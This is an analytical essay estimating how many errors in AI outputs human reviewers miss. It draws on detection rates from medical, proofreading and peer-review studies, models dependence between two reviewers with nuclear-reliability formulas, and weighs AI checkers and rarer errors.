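In some tasks, a checker compares two things that are both in view, such as a packet and an order. In others, the checker has to notice that something looks wrong without having anything to compare it to. In the hardest tasks, nothing looks wrong, and the checker has to judge whether the content is sound or something is missing.

| Detection requires | Task | Errors | How measured | Detection rate |
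|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Pharmacists compare filled doses with orders | Wrong drug, strength or quantity | Planted | 88% |
| | The same check in daily work | The same | Second inspection | 79% |
| | Pharmacists compare pills with a reference image | Wrong medicine | Planted | 81% |
| | Nurses compare armband with drug label | Wrong patient | Planted | 15% with old checklist, 80% with new |
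| Noticing an anomaly | Students proofread essays | Misspellings | Planted | 87–91% |
| | Professionals proofread printed newspapers | Language errors | Pooled finds of three people and a program | 36–57% |
| | Inspectors examine painted steel close up | Cracks | Known cracks | 65% |
| | Radiologists read mammograms at work | Cancers | Known cases added to routine work | 70% |
| Judging substance or omissions | Pharmacy staff check doctors' orders, with software | Unsafe orders | Planted | 59% |
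| | Students inspect a spreadsheet | Spreadsheet errors | Planted | 63% |
| | Referees read medical papers | Serious flaws | Planted | 25–34% |
| | Physicians edit AI-drafted replies | Mostly clinical errors | Planted | 33% |
| | Nurses check chemotherapy | Clinical decision errors | Planted | 0% |
| Probably both matching and judging | Nurses check medicines alone | Medication errors | Planted | 66% |

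The rates are lowest for judging, but the studies also differed in who did the checking and in how rare and difficult the errors were, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence. The chemotherapy nurses who found at least 80% of the wrongly programmed pumps found none of the clinical decision errors. Among nurses who treated a simulated patient and checked alone, 54% found the wrong vial but only 9% found the wrong dose.

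Matching works only if people make the comparison, and many nurses with the old checklist did not. Labelling errors on fresh produce cost British supermarkets an estimated £50 million a year, so Smith-Spark, Katz and colleagues (2015) tested ways of checking labels. People new to the task were more accurate when a computer led them through the check than when they used their own method.

People notice some anomalies far more often than others because some faults are much easier to see. AI-written text probably resembles the printed newspapers more than the student essays. AI systems seldom misspell words, so their text already lacks most of the errors that proofreaders find easily.

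### One reviewer

Suppose an organization reviews 10,000 AI outputs, and 1% of them contain one subtle error each. That makes 100 errors. The number that reviewers miss depends on the kind of output:

| Output | Rate borrowed from | Detection rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data copied from a document that the reviewer has open | Pharmacists checking filled doses | 88% | 12 |
| Summary of a document that the reviewer knows | Nurses checking medicines alone | 66% | 34 |
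| Analysis, research or advice | Referees reading papers | 30% | 70 |

The match is least certain for the summary, because a reviewer can compare its figures with the original document but has to judge whether it leaves out something important. The 88% catch rate for copied data is also rather optimistic, because it comes from a test with planted errors. If reviewers caught 79%, as pharmacists did in daily work, they would miss 21 of 100 errors instead of 12.

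Many outputs can contain more than one kind of error. A market analysis, for example, might miscopy a sales figure or ignore a competitor. If the 100 errors are split evenly between the kind reviewers catch 88% of the time and the kind they catch 30% of the time, reviewers will miss 6 of the first kind and 35 of the second, or 41 in total.

The estimate depends much more on the choice of catch rate than on chance. If reviewers have a 66% chance of catching each of 100 unrelated errors, they will usually miss between 25 and 43. Using the borrowed rates, the estimate ranges from 12 to 70 missed errors.

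All these figures assume that someone reads every output. Reading them at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. If reviewers read only half the outputs and catch 66% of the errors in those, 67 of the 100 errors remain. Partial reading seems common, since only a quarter of the programmers in one survey said they read every line of AI-written code before running it.

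Reviewers will also flag some sound work. The pharmacists who compared pills with a reference image rejected 81% of the wrong bottles and 5.4% of the right ones. At those rates, reviewers would flag 81 of the 100 faulty outputs and about 535 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. After many days of this, reviewers might well start to demand more evidence before flagging anything, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

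### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 34% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they miss about 12% (0.34 × 0.34). Real pairs usually miss more because they tend to overlook the same errors.

Nuclear safety analysts have a standard way of allowing for dependence between one person's failure and the next. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories described it in their 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written for the US nuclear regulator. They defined five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability of a second failure after a first.

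Applied to reviewers, k is the probability that the second reviewer would miss an error if the two were independent. The table uses 0.337, the share of errors that nurses missed when they checked alone in Westbrook's trial:

| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | With k = 0.337 | Errors both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.34 | 11 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.37 | 12 |
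| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.43 | 15 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.67 | 23 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 34 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one. If a is the degree of dependence, the chance of a second miss is

a + (1 − a)k

The handbook's levels correspond to values of *a* of 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. The value of *a* can be read as the share of cases in which the second reviewer is certain to repeat the first one's miss. In the rest, the second reviewer checks independently.

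In the nursing trial, pairs missed 22.3% of the errors and single nurses missed 33.7%. If the first nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone, the second nurse missed 66% (0.223 / 0.337) of the errors the first had missed. High dependence would give 67%. This comparison is in neither the handbook nor the trial, and the close agreement is partly luck. The second nurse's miss rate would be 78% using the trial's adjusted estimate of the benefit, and 48%, which is close to moderate dependence, if only experienced nurses are counted.

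The formula can also be rearranged to calculate the degree of dependence from a study's results. If c is the observed chance of a second miss after a first, then a = (c − k) / (1 − k). Applied to earlier studies of pairs, it gives:

| Task | One checker misses | Both miss | Second misses after a first miss | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers search blurred images for a letter | 60% | 29% | 48% | 0% |
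| Radiologists read breast MRI scans | 20% | 9% | 45% | 31% |
| Radiologists read barium X-rays of the bowel | 32% | 18% | 56% | 36% |
| Radiologists read chest X-rays for lung cancer | 67% | 54% | 81% | 41% |
| Nurses check medicines | 33.7% | 22.3% | 66% | 49% |

For the volunteers, the formula gives a negative number, which counts as zero. The calculation assumes both checkers are equally good. It also counts any drop in effort when people work in pairs as dependence.

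Excluding the volunteers, the results lie between 30% and 50%, so assuming high dependence between two reviewers is slightly pessimistic and assuming independence is very optimistic. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions notes that double-checks in hospitals may never be truly independent, however carefully the hospital defines them.

According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the handbook's values of 5%, 14.3% and 50% and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from the errors of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%.

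These estimates are rough, because each pair of actions had only 12 to 16 trials and failed together once or twice. They also concern one person's successive actions, not two people checking the same work. The nuclear industry has kept working on the problem. In 2025 the research institute EPRI released a new way of analysing dependence, which Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*.

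Swain and Guttmann also assumed that, in routine checks, a checker misses 10% of another person's errors when using written materials and 20% without them. They assumed that a second checker misses 50%, and they counted no benefit from any further checkers. The 10% is a little lower than the 12% to 21% that pharmacists missed when they compared doses with written orders, and much lower than the nurses' 34%. But Swain and Guttmann put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, so the measured rates are within their range.

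The next table applies a degree of dependence of 30% to 50% to the 100 AI errors:

| Detection rate of one reviewer | One reviewer misses | Two miss, if independent | Two miss, at 30–50% dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 66% | 34 | 12 | 18–23 |
| 30% | 70 | 49 | 55–60 |

Assuming that reviewers miss errors independently distorts the estimate most, in relative terms, when the reviewers are good. At a detection rate of 88%, the estimate is that one error would remain after a second review, but five to seven is more likely.

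In the middle case, the second reviewer catches 11 to 16 more errors by reading the 10,000 outputs again. Each error caught takes 600 to 900 reviews, or 100 to 150 hours at ten minutes a review. This could be worthwhile for outputs such as drug doses, but hardly for routine emails. The second reviewer may also catch fewer errors than the table shows, because only 0.34% of the outputs are still faulty after the first review, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

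### Better AI and rarer errors

As AI systems improve, reviewers will see fewer errors and may catch a smaller share of them, but the number that remain can still fall. If 10% of outputs are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of all outputs are still faulty after review. If better AI reduces the share of faulty outputs to 1% and reviewers then catch only 60% of those, 0.4% are still faulty.

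The drop from 80% to 60% is a fairly cautious assumption. In the luggage experiment, the detection rate fell by 23 percentage points when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In the mammogram study, where the difference in prevalence was similar, the detection rate was 18 points lower in the clinic than in the laboratory. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% is much smaller, so the effect might be smaller too.

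In this example, 1% of the better system's outputs are faulty before review, compared with 2% of the older system's outputs after review, so fewer errors would remain even if reviewers caught nothing. In general, a new system leaves fewer errors even without review if its error rate is lower than the old system's error rate after review.

With the better system, an organization that stopped reviewing would still see its faulty outputs rise from 0.4% to 1%. But reviewers have to read much more to find each error. They catch 60 errors in 10,000 outputs, or one for about every 170 outputs, compared with 800, or one for every 12 or 13 outputs, with the older system.

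The total number of errors can rise even as the rate falls, because people may use a better system more. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are still faulty after review, 200 errors remain, but if the rate falls to 0.4% while the number of outputs grows to 100,000, 400 remain. People may also give better systems more important work, so that each remaining error does more harm.

The detection rate can also fall because developers remove the easy errors first. In the mixed case above, 50 errors were easy to catch and 50 were hard, and reviewers caught 59 of the 100. If developers remove 40 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, reviewers catch about 9 of the 10 remaining easy errors and 15 of the 50 hard ones. Their detection rate falls from 59% to 40% (24 of 60), although they are no less careful, and the number of errors they miss falls from 41 to 36.

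### Whether the rates apply to AI work

The few direct tests on AI work agree fairly well with the borrowed rates. When the AI wrongly approved a misfilled bottle, pharmacists still rejected it 80% of the time, about as often as pharmacists catch wrong doses in daily work. Physicians corrected 33% of the faulty AI drafts, and referees report 25% to 34% of the serious flaws in medical papers. But two bottles and four drafts are far too few to confirm the estimate.

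Reviewers of AI work might miss fewer errors than the borrowed rates imply, because they often have tools that the people in those studies lacked. A programmer can run the code, and a researcher can look up a citation. These checks replace some of the judging with matching, since a test compares the program's result with the expected one.

Such tools help only with the errors they test for. In a hospital pharmacy, barcode scanning did not reduce errors in quantities or warning labels. Software tests will likewise miss a requirement that nobody thought to test. Even with such tools, human reviewers of ChatGPT's code found fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did.

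Another AI system can also check the work. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers. Suppose a person misses 34 of the 100 errors and an AI checker alone would catch 60%. If their misses are independent, 14 errors remain. At 50% dependence, 24 remain. An AI checker could therefore help about as much as a second person, or more, at much lower cost, if someone can deal with its false alarms. But a checker that uses the same model as the author may overlook the same kinds of errors, so the dependence could be higher than 50%.

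Telling reviewers exactly what to look for might also help. A list seems to have helped radiologists notice the breast tumour and inexperienced referees notice missing information. An organization that knows its AI system's typical errors could list them for reviewers.

One reason to expect reviewers to do worse is that they usually see the AI system's answer before they have worked out their own. Physicians gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI system CORA disagreed with them. The pharmacists, who could compare two images, showed no such loss when the AI wrongly approved a bottle. Seeing the AI's answer first may therefore do more harm when reviewers have to rely on judgment than when they can check whether two things match.

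Errors in AI-written text may also be harder to catch because the text is fluent, but there is little direct evidence for this, and the borrowed rates already cover some well-hidden errors.

AI errors differ more clearly from human errors in how they repeat. Different people tend to make different slips, but an AI system can make the same mistake for everyone who asks the same question. Suppose all 100 errors are one false claim repeated in 100 outputs. Reviewers who don't know it is false may miss all 100. The estimate of 34 missed errors could then be right on average but far off in any particular case.

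Repetition can also help reviewers. Suppose 100 reviewers each see the false claim once and each has a 1% chance of recognizing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If that person reports the claim instead of only fixing their own copy, the organization can search the other outputs for it and correct all 100.

The most serious problem for the estimate may be errors that a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize. The referees, nurses and pharmacists in these studies were checking work in their own field, but people increasingly use AI for work they could not do themselves. Suppose a reviewer cannot recognize 40 of the 100 errors and catches 80% of the other 60, finding 48 and missing 52. A second, independent reviewer with the same training would catch 80% of the 12 recognizable errors that the first one missed, leaving about 42. Even with more such reviewers,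 at least 40 errors will remain unless someone tests the output, consults a source or asks a person who knows the subject better.
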